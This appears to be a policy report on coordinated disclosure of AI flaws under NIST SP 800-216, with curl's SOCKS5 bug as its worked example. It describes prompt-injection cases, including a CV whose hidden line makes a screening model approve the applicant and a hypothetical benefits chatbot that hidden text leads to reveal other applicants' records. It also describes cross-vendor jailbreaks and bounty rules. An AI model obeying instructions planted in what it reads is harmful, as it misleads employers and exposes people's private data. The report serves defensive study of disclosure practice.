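# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI systems and NIST SP 800-216

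## How coordinated disclosure works and what differs for AI

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security weakness privately to those who can repair it, giving them time to do so, and then publishing it on an agreed date. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can exploit to breach its security. CVD developed for ordinary software over about thirty years. AI developers have since adopted it for their models and for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge that the reporting of AI flaws is decades behind the reporting of software flaws.

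CVD is a compromise between silence and immediate publication. If the person who finds a weakness (the reporter) only ever tells the company or project that makes the product (the developer), users keep running a vulnerable product without knowing it, the developer has little reason to hurry, and an attacker may find the same weakness independently. If the reporter publishes at once, attackers can exploit the weakness before users have a fix to install. Under CVD, the details stay private for a period, called an embargo, while the developer works on a fix. Many reporters set the embargo's limit in advance, often at 90, 45 or 30 days.

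No embargo is safe for everyone. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and as more parties join it, and advises publishing sooner if attackers are already using the weakness. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordinator, which is a third party that passes reports to everyone affected and arranges the timing.

### One bug from report to advisory

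curl is an open-source program and code library for moving data over the internet, and many other applications contain it. On Saturday 30 September 2023 Jay Satiro, a long-standing contributor, reported a bug in the way curl talks to a SOCKS5 proxy, a server that relays traffic. As curl's *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023) explains, such a proxy accepts host names of up to 255 bytes. Given a longer name, curl should have looked up the address itself. On a slow connection it could instead copy the whole name into a stretch of memory too small to hold it, and overwrite whatever lay beyond. Attackers can sometimes turn that kind of error into control of the machine.

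The report went in through HackerOne, a website for private bug reports, where only the reporter and curl's security team could read it. The team then had to decide whether it described a real vulnerability. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the project had received almost 600 reports in six years, and only a small fraction did. This one was plainly genuine, but its severity was harder to judge. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, recounts in *Daniel's week* (2023) that the team discussed calling it critical before settling on high.

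On Monday the project announced that an early release was coming, without saying what was wrong. On Tuesday Stenberg sent the details to a private mailing list for the makers of Linux and BSD operating systems, so that they could prepare corrected packages. Large companies began writing to ask for the details. Stenberg refused everyone except members of that list and customers who had a support contract and a good reason to know. When companies asked which of their suppliers had received the information, Stenberg would not tell them.

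The corrected version, curl 8.4.0, came out on 11 October, eleven days after the report. With it came the advisory, the notice that tells users about a flaw and what to do about it. The advisory named the affected versions (7.69.0 to 8.3.0), explained the mistake in detail, and recommended upgrading or applying the patch. Either is a remediation, meaning that it removes the flaw. Users could also stop using the affected type of proxy connection, a mitigation that temporarily lowers the risk. After publication, a researcher known as RyotaK pointed out another way to misuse the same bug, and curl added it to the advisory.

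Each user still had to install the new version. CERT/CC counts this deployment as the last phase of the disclosure process, after discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, and public awareness.

Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project now keeps only high- and critical-severity flaws private and asks reporters to post the rest on the public bug tracker. Operating-system makers get at most seven days' warning. The team adds the fix for a private flaw to the public code no more than 48 hours before release, because anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw.

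### Identifiers, scores and standards

The curl bug is listed as CVE-2023-38545. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the MITRE Corporation manages for the US government. Its numbers let people in different organisations be sure that they mean the same bug. MITRE authorises other organisations to issue numbers for their own products, and curl is now one of them. A developer with this authority has the first say on whether a reported problem in its product counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg's account of *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes a reporter who went to MITRE after curl declined to issue a number for a bug in how it matched host names. The curl team told MITRE that it stood by its decision.

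The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is also a standard. It grades a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 on factors such as how an attacker reaches it and what damage can follow. The score is less exact than it looks. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38545* lists three base scores for the curl bug: 8.1 from Red Hat itself, 8.8 from the CVE programme's site and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. A 9.8 is critical on the CVSS scale, while the other two scores are high. The curl project publishes no CVSS scores and calls the system broken.

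Two international standards describe the developer's work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which includes receiving reports from outside the organisation and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which includes investigating and ranking reports internally and producing fixes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based SP 800-216, its guideline for federal agencies, on both standards, with "minimal changes" according to NIST's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (2021).

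While an embargo lasts, people who share the details need a quick way to say how far they may travel. The Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident-response teams called FIRST maintains, supplies one as a set of colour labels:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals the sender addresses |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know; a stricter form leaves out the clients |
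| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are a convention. They work as long as recipients honour them, and nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a red message.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the wider class of flaws

Two kinds of attack on AI systems recur in disclosure disputes. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

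The attacks differ in whom they harm. In the recruiting case, an outsider deceives the system and harms the employer. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that the victim is often unclear. This matters for advisories because curl's users could protect themselves once they knew about the bug, whereas a chatbot's users mostly have nothing to protect themselves from, and a few are the people the developer wants to keep from learning about the jailbreak.

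Many AI problems involve no attacker, so researchers in the field prefer the broader word "flaw" to "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This second definition depends heavily on the developer's own documentation, and if that documentation is vague enough, few behaviours would count as flaws.

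If the recruiting system marks down applicants from one ethnic group, against its maker's policy, it has a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. Its openness to hidden instructions is also a flaw, and because someone can exploit it to breach security, it is a vulnerability too. An employer who lets the system send out rejections without a person checking them has created a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to harm. Once a qualified applicant has lost a job that way, there has been an incident, an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability the same way, noting only that safety engineers favour the first word and security professionals the second.

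### Five ways AI strains the practice

Whether AI needs its own disclosure rules is an open question. On one view, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model, and the sequence that curl followed should apply to AI too. Cattell and colleagues think the sequence needs substantial changes and propose a separate one for AI, with an independent panel to settle disputes. The case for adapting it rests on five differences, some clearer than others.

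A model's behaviour is statistical, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A single success therefore proves little, and a report should give a success rate. If a prompt works with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer who tries a jailbreak that works 5 per cent of the time has only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it work in ten attempts, and could easily dismiss a sound report. Checking a fix takes more testing. Even if a prompt fails a hundred times in a row, its success rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a 3 per cent success rate, an attacker who can make a hundred attempts would very probably succeed at least once.

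It is also less clear when an AI failure deserves a report. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails. Even thousands of misses may call for no more than routine retraining, but a repeatable way to evade the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. Problems can also be harder to verify, because most commercial models run on the developer's servers, often with no version visible to the user, and outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model. By contrast, anyone can still download curl 8.3.0 and test it.

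Fixes for AI vulnerabilities are often partial. Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query, by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can always reword, so it is better to limit what the system can do, for instance by denying it privileged tools while it reads a stranger's email. Without a complete fix, there is no event of the kind that normally ends an embargo. curl could publish on the day its bug was fixed, but a developer who has cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60 per cent to 4 must choose a date on other grounds. Developers of hosted AI can change the model for every user at once, without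 waiting for each of them to upgrade, but they can't do this for models whose weights people have already downloaded.

One flaw may also work on many developers' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one jailbreak that affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that affected seven. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every service it affected. Ordinary software has shared flaws too, usually because many products contain the same component, and fixing that component can fix them all, but these services had no shared component to fix. Most of the listed developers received notice on 6 March 2025, but X received it only on 8 April, 17 days before publication. DeepSeek, the only developer with a statement in the record, called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it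 was an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought their spread across so many services made an attack more likely.

Several parties share responsibility for an AI product. The model's maker can train it to resist hidden instructions, the company that builds an application on it can restrict its tools, and the organisation that deploys the application can keep a person in charge of decisions. A reporter who sees only the finished product may not know which party was at fault. In February 2025 CERT/CC published a note on PandasAI, a tool that lets people question their data in plain language, because prompt injection could make it run arbitrary code. The fix lay largely in the application, which ran the model's output as code. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and whether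 the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

The most important difference for publication is that the prompt that proves a jailbreak may itself be the attack. Anyone can paste a jailbreak prompt, whereas readers of curl's advisory still needed skill to turn its explanation into a working exploit. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study that ran attacks against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publishes the general strategies but withholds the exact prompts, which researchers can request. Its author notified none of the three companies, reasoning that the strategies were already well known. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the exact prompts were dangerous enough to withhold from the public, they would have been useful to the developers.

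If a disclosure withholds the exploit, outsiders cannot reproduce the claim to check it. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argued for including working exploits more often in machine-learning disclosures, because published attacks tended to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access to the system or changes in lighting. That criticism is fair for laboratory attacks on image classifiers but much weaker for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. Evidence from image generators can be illegal to possess, as when a model produces child sexual abuse material, so a reporter who attaches it as proof may commit an offence.

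The cases below test how well private reporting, an embargo and a public advisory protect people when the flaw is in a model or an agent. They also raise the questions of who should see the details before the public does and what changes once the law requires reporting.

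## NIST SP 800-216: who handles a report and who sees the details

NIST SP 800-216 is the US government's guideline for handling reports of vulnerabilities in its own computer systems. At curl, one small team received the report, wrote the fix and chose who could read the details early. A federal report can involve more parties, because the affected system may be run by one agency, used by several others, and built by a contractor on software that a company sells worldwide. The guideline assigns each stage to someone and includes a few short provisions on who may see the details before a fix exists.

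### Legal origin and force

The US Congress ordered the guideline in section 5 of the *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020*. Section 5 covers every information system that an agency owns or controls, not just networked devices such as sensors and cameras. It also covers the contractors who supply those systems and their subcontractors at any tier. Congress gave NIST 180 days and told it to follow ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 as closely as practicable. NIST published a draft on 7 June 2021, five days after the deadline. The final version, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), followed almost two years later.

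Nearly every recommendation in NIST SP 800-216 uses the word "should", which Schaffer and colleagues define as "preferred but not necessarily required". The guideline covers software, hardware and digital services under federal control, including commercial and open-source software that government systems use. It applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. Companies and other outside organizations may follow it voluntarily.

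Section 7 of the Act adds one hard sanction, which bars an agency from buying or using a device if the agency's chief information officer finds that the device prevents compliance with the guideline. The ban applies only to Internet of Things devices, which the Act describes as having a sensor or actuator that interacts with the physical world, so it would not stop an agency from buying a chatbot whose supplier ignores SP 800-216. Agencies can also waive the ban on several grounds.

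Civilian agencies' binding duties come from *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued in September 2020 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks. The directive gave agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and two years to bring every internet-accessible system under it. National security systems and certain military and intelligence systems are excluded. Schaffer and colleagues wrote SP 800-216 to fit with the directive, so some of the guideline's recommendations are also legal obligations for civilian agencies.

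### The route of a report

Anyone can be a reporter, including a member of the public or someone who works on the vulnerable system. The Vulnerability Disclosure Program Office (VDPO) is the office closest to that system, ideally part of an existing security team. It works with the system's owner to get the problem fixed, and a large agency may have many such offices. The Federal Coordination Body (FCB) sits above them and is a group of agencies that each serve a defined part of the government, such as the military or the civilian side. NIST SP 800-216 describes the FCB by its functions and does not list its members. An external coordinator is any other organisation that takes on the report. This includes third parties such as CERT/CC and also the company or project that makes the affected software, which elsewhere would be called the developer.

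A reporter may write to an FCB member or directly to a VDPO. The report should describe the affected product or service, explain how to find or reproduce the problem, and set out what the vulnerability makes possible. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that agencies design their forms to collect further information:

- the product's name and affected versions
- the host or network interface where the problem appears
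- the type of vulnerability
- the possible root cause, or the CVE number if one exists
- proof-of-concept code, meaning a small program that demonstrates the vulnerability, or other substantial evidence
- the tools and steps needed to reproduce the behaviour
- an estimate of impact and severity
- other products, components, services or suppliers that the problem may affect
- the reporter's disclosure plans, including any embargo and publication date

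If the vulnerability affects several systems, the report should also mention what they have in common and whether the other systems' owners know about it. The recipient confirms receipt and keeps in touch with the reporter as the work goes on. A VDPO should send its FCB member a copy of every report it receives directly, along with the findings of any research it carries out itself. The FCB member enters these in a central database.

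FCB members should then triage reports by how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability, how exposed government systems are to it, and how badly it would affect users. They can start from a CVSS score and adjust it for the systems the government runs. If a shared component is more dangerous in one system than in another, the highest calculated severity sets the priority.

Suppose three agencies use the same library to open uploaded files. In two of them, an attacker could only slow down a public web page, and the severity score is 5.3. In the third, an attacker could read and alter medical records, and the score is 9.1. Under SP 800-216, the report's priority is based on the 9.1. ISO/IEC 30111 recommends using the severity in the most common configuration, which here would be 5.3. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a note and attribute it to focus. The ISO standard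 is for makers of products that customers may set up in many ways, while the government is looking at systems it has already deployed. Their rule protects the agency with the unusual configuration, but it makes the report more urgent than necessary for the other two.

The FCB member and the VDPOs then identify the system the report concerns, followed by the vulnerable software within it. These are separate steps because a reporter may identify a government web server without knowing what runs on it. The search may take several rounds. If the software is commercial or open source, the FCB member or VDPO forwards the report to its owner, or to an industry coordinator if that is not possible. The FCB should then follow the owner's progress and keep both the reporter and the affected offices informed. If the government developed or supports the software, the VDPO takes control of the report.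 Every vulnerability should end up with a single VDPO at the lowest suitable level.

To verify the report, staff try to reproduce the behaviour, look for the root cause and check related products. If they conclude that no vulnerability exists, the office that first received the report should explain why, and the reporter can submit more evidence. If they confirm a vulnerability, the VDPO makes sure that the system's owner mitigates or remediates it. Testing should show that the fix works, leaves the product usable and introduces no new vulnerability.

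The last decision is whether to publish an advisory. The text is inconsistent about who makes it. In one passage the VDPO decides, while in two others the system's owner does, in one of them together with the VDPO. For a vulnerability in several government systems, the FCB member decides. Schaffer and colleagues list five circumstances in which an agency may consider public disclosure, and any one is enough:

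- The vulnerability is not publicly known, which they equate with having no CVE number.
- People outside the government use the system.
- Personal or other sensitive information may have been exposed.
- A defect in the product could affect the security of users outside the agency.
- The public is at risk of harm or needs to do something, such as install a patch or change a password.

Schaffer and colleagues think an agency probably doesn't need to publish an advisory if its staff have already fixed the system and found no sign that anyone exploited the vulnerability. In coordinated disclosure, publication usually follows the fix. The exception makes sense for a website that the agency repaired itself, since users have nothing to install, but it also means that outsiders may never learn what went wrong. In the rare cases where an official advisory would be inappropriate, the guideline suggests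 that a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, could still credit reporters by listing them in a public log.

### Who may see the details

The guideline's provisions on secrecy are scattered, and most are a sentence long. Agencies should give reporters a confidential way to send sensitive information, which can be a web form, an issue tracker, a commercial reporting service or an email address. FCB members and VDPOs should communicate securely. Within an agency, the VDPO should restrict unpublished vulnerability information and personal information about the reporter to staff and units with a need to know. Each VDPO should also adopt safeguards against premature disclosure, but Schaffer and colleagues let the office choose which ones.

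The FCB database is the weak point in this arrangement. It collects reports of unfixed vulnerabilities from every office its members serve, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at any single VDPO. Yet the guideline addresses its need-to-know provision to VDPOs and has no matching provision for FCB staff. Other federal security rules presumably protect the database, but they do not settle whether one FCB member should be able to search another's reports.

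CISA acknowledges in its directive that telling people who are not essential to developing a mitigation may increase the risk of exploitation. It justifies its own access by saying that it can help resolve the problem and may know of others who need to be told. Since 17 September 2026, CISA has also hosted its own platform for private reports, VINCE-NT. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it replaces a platform that CISA had sponsored but CERT/CC had hosted since 2020.

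SP 800-216 distinguishes an advisory for the users of one system from an advisory for the world, and when several products share a vulnerability, it recommends that their owners coordinate their advisories. It does not rank recipients, and has no equivalent of the Traffic Light Protocol's colours or of curl's private list for operating-system makers. For example, twelve agencies might use a vulnerable commercial product, and two of them might hold especially sensitive records. SP 800-216 does not specify whether to tell those two first, tell all twelve together, or tell none until the developer has a patch, and need to know could justify any of these.

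The finished advisory should give users enough information to recognise an affected product and protect themselves, but not so much that it enables exploitation. Schaffer and colleagues then list helpful additions, including proof-of-concept code "to safely test for the existence of the vulnerability". These two recommendations are compatible for much ordinary software, because a test can often detect a vulnerable version without attacking it, but they are harder to reconcile for a language model. A tester can replace a harmful request with a harmless one, such as asking the model to print a particular word, but an attacker who reads the test can change the request back.

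### Deadlines and the reporter's freedom to publish

Under the guideline, each VDPO should set expected response times and a target schedule for developing fixes, but there is no fixed deadline for fixing or publishing a vulnerability. If the reporter plans to go public, the FCB can work out a timetable with them, for instance by timing publication to match the release of a patch.

CISA's directive is more specific and requires agencies to set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports. CISA recommends at most three business days for acknowledgement, seven days for assessment and 90 days for resolution. These are not compulsory deadlines for fixing a vulnerability, and CISA accepts that cases involving many parties may take longer. However, agencies must report their performance every quarter, including the number of valid reports still open after 90 days.

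The directive also limits an agency's power over reporters. An agency must accept anonymous reports, may not restrict testing to vetted researchers or US citizens, and must promise not to pursue or recommend legal action over research that follows its policy in good faith. It may ask a reporter to wait a reasonable time before publishing. CISA says a wait starts to become unreasonable after 90 days, and tells agencies not to try to limit publication once the vulnerability is fixed. The reporter can then write about what happened even if the agency decides an advisory is unnecessary.

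In the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret for uses such as intelligence gathering. CISA forbids agencies to submit anything they receive under their disclosure policies to this process, and it makes the same promise about reports it receives itself. SP 800-216 contains no such assurance. Such an assurance may matter more to a reporter deciding whether to trust the government with a working exploit than any of the guideline's provisions on secure email.

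On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) set binding deadlines for patching in Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer others. According to ExecutiveGov, urgency depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the vulnerability is in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a vulnerability that meets all four criteria. A vulnerability known only to its reporter and the agency would not normally be in the catalogue, so the three-day limit would not apply to it.

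### An invented case: the benefits chatbot

In a hypothetical case, staff at a federal agency that pays disability benefits have built a chatbot for the agency's website on a commercial model, which runs on the developer's servers. Applicants can upload documents and ask questions about them. To answer, the chatbot searches the agency's case records through an account that can open every file. A researcher uploads a letter containing an instruction in hidden text. In 6 of 20 attempts, the chatbot follows the instruction and replies with the names and addresses of other applicants.

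SP 800-216 applies here as written because the chatbot is a federal information system and an attacker can exploit the weakness to breach its security. The researcher reports the weakness through the agency's web form and may remain anonymous. They may send the agency a screenshot that includes other applicants' details, but the agency's policy must forbid them to give that data to any third party. The VDPO confirms receipt and copies the report to its FCB member. The agency must also inform CISA immediately, because the chatbot relies on a commercial service and the problem is likely to affect that service's other customers.

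The researcher's permission to test is less clear. CISA tells agencies to confirm that an outside supplier allows testing before they include its service in their policy's scope. If the model's developer refuses, the agency can authorise tests of its own application but not of the model, even though uploading a single letter in practice tests both.

The rule about the highest severity suits this case. A federal museum might use the same model for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The same hidden text might make it produce nonsense, but the museum's chatbot has no records to leak. If most government chatbots were like the museum's, the ISO approach would give the report a low priority. The harm a model's weakness can cause depends heavily on the data and tools each organisation connects to the model, so the worst case is a better guide than the typical one.

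Routing this report is harder because the guideline sends government software to the VDPO and commercial software to its developer, and the leak involves both. The agency gave the chatbot access to every file, and the developer's model obeyed text that it should have treated as data. A sensible FCB member would leave the first problem with the VDPO and forward the second to the developer, after removing the applicants' details. But the developer might have no channel for receiving the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 companies that sell AI products, found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel and only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. SP 800-216's fallback is an industry coordinator, which can pass on the report but cannot change the model.

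The agency can remediate the leak, which is its own part of the problem, by limiting the chatbot's account to the file of the applicant who has signed in. Hidden text can then no longer expose other people's records, even though the model remains vulnerable and may still follow instructions in it. Staff can check the limit as they would any other access control.

The developer has no comparable way to prove a fix, since repeated tests can show only that this wording now rarely works. In the guideline, a mitigation is temporary, and a remediation ends the vulnerability or the likelihood of its exploitation. Retraining that permanently makes the attack succeed less often, without stopping it, fits neither term. This affects publication, because an advisory normally comes out when a remediation is ready. The guideline allows an earlier advisory if a temporary mitigation will prevent exploitation,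 but a lower success rate does not prevent exploitation.

The agency must now look for earlier leaks, because the directive requires it to assess past harm and handle any it finds as an incident. The case for telling the public is strong if its records show that strangers obtained applicants' details. If only the researcher did, the guideline gives reasons for and against an advisory. The agency has fixed its system and found no malicious use, so an advisory about the chatbot is unnecessary. But the model's weakness could harm other organisations' users, which is one of the five grounds for disclosure, and the FCB should work towards a public advisory when commercial software is responsible. Before attackers learn about the hidden text, the other organisations using the model would want to know how the agency closed the leak. An advisory could recommend that they restrict their chatbots'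 access to records, and leave out the wording of the attack.

CVE numbers are a poor test of whether an AI vulnerability is already public. A prompt can circulate widely on social media without receiving a CVE number. In early 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. They also describe a way to evade the security company Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the evasion, but it received no CVE number. An agency that relied on the guideline's shorthand would class that evasion as not publicly known.

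The report's version and severity fields also need adapting. If the researcher can't see a version number, they should give the date and time of each attempt. The agency can add the model's identifier from its logs, the standing instructions it gave the chatbot, and the tools and records the chatbot could access. CVSS can score the leak because it measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a crime may do none of these kinds of damage and so score zero. CVSS also lets an assessor mark an attack as complex, but not record that it succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts.

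*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate AI identifiers and an AI severity score. In its worked example, an attack that reveals whether particular data was used to train a model scores 9.0 out of 10 because it exposes confidential information, is moderately easy to carry out and affects a broad range of applications. Those reasons are sensible, but they could as easily support a 7. A new scale would need rules for turning such judgements into numbers before two assessors could be expected to agree.

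Schaffer and colleagues use "vulnerability" only for security vulnerabilities in information systems, which limits the guideline most clearly when there is no attacker. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells applicants with poor English that they do not qualify, and some of them give up their claims. This could hurt more people than the leak did, but the guideline sets no priority for such a report, assigns no office to receive it and provides no test for whether to tell the applicants. An agency could use the same web form and staff for it, but would have to write the rules itself.

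### Current standing

SP 800-216 is still NIST's final guideline. NIST warns on the project's web page, last updated in May 2025, that the project lead has left and that replies to inquiries may be slow. This suggests that nobody is actively preparing a revision.

In SP 800-216, Schaffer and colleagues recommend linking to the National Vulnerability Database because NIST analyses each CVE entry there. Since 15 April 2026, however, NIST has no longer tried to analyse every entry. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, explains that CVE submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST now prioritises vulnerabilities that are known to be exploited, or that affect software used in the federal government or certain critical software. Federal offices should therefore notice the change less than most users of the database.

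In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) says NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an "AI-driven environment". NIST also asked how the database could work better with disclosure programmes. Comments closed on 13 October. The answers could eventually help with the chatbot's missing version number, but NIST says it is mainly concerned with the use of AI to find and manage software vulnerabilities.

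The White House has taken the same approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. The order does not mention SP 800-216 or flaws in AI models themselves. The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Its work overlaps with the FCB's, so an agency could be unsure which of them should hold a given report.

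NIST wrote a companion to SP 800-218, its guideline on secure software development, with practices specific to developing AI models (SP 800-218A). SP 800-216 has no such companion, and no agency or researcher appears to have published a proposal to apply it to AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference from its text. A developer's security team could do the work of a VDPO and follow the need-to-know rule without much difficulty. The FCB would be harder to reproduce. It can collect copies of reports because its members and the VDPOs belong to one government, whereas competing AI companies have no common superior and may not want a shared database of their unfixed flaws. SP 800-216 does allow FCB members to serve industry sectors, such as health care, but a company's participation would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

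## What AI developers' disclosure programmes accept

AI companies write their own rules for handling reports about their models. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what outsiders may test, where to send a report and when they may publish. In a bug bounty programme, the company also pays for valid reports. Both practices come from ordinary software security, and companies disagree about how much of a model's behaviour these programmes should cover.

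### The policies of 264 companies

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines. They found 168 policies, some little more than a contact address, and closely studied those of the 48 companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before several of the programmes described below began.

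Companies that make models did better than the sample as a whole, in which 36 per cent had no reporting channel and 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. About half of the model makers mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8 per cent had no channel. The researchers also counted how many policies accepted or excluded each kind of problem:

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
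| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks at the highest rates, although harmful output had more exclusions in total. The numbers are small, but companies tend to accept reports of familiar kinds of damage, such as access to another customer's data, and hesitate over reports about what the model wrote. A prompt injection that exposes another user's files might therefore qualify as a data leak even at a company that generally excludes prompt injection. When companies explained an exclusion, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility.

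The researchers then compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include visible failures than security holes that companies fix quietly, so the actual mismatch may be smaller.

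The study sorts the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These companies say how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, OpenAI among them, direct AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.
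- **Silent (115 companies).** Their policies do not mention AI, but they may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy never mentions AI vulnerabilities.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** Seven refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 are the companies with no channel.

The last label is misleading, because a young company without a security contact may not have decided to reject anything. Readers also can't infer much from "proactive" about how a programme treats jailbreaks, which Google lists among its exclusions.

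### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI offers its largest rewards for ordinary security vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it raised the maximum to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic replaced its unpaid disclosure programme with a public bounty in May 2026. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, but researchers can report them by email. OpenAI's security bounty rules of July 2024 also excluded jailbreaks and referred researchers to a feedback form, explaining that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks out of its policy on assigning CVE numbers, so a jailbreak can be reported and fixed without entering the public CVE catalogue.

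On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500. General jailbreaks are again out of scope, but researchers can report text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. The hidden letter in the benefits chatbot example worked in 6 of 20 attempts, so an attack on an OpenAI agent with the same success rate would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 300 of every 1,000 users' agents it reached.

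A threshold like this spares staff from investigating one-off failures, but its effect depends on how many attempts a reporter makes. An attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. OpenAI's announcement does not set a minimum number of attempts.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes that researchers must apply to join. These programmes cover universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and currently focus on biological threats. OpenAI made its programme permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

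Jailbreak reports are easier to judge against a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI could check a claim against the ten questions without deciding how to repair the model, which weakens its 2024 objection to including jailbreaks in a bounty.

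Researchers who join the private programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the confidentiality terms are much stricter than for security bugs:

| Programme | Publishing a finding | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (2024 rules) | Once OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days | No stated exception to confidentiality |
| OpenAI, biology (2025 terms) | The NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications | No stated exception to the NDA |
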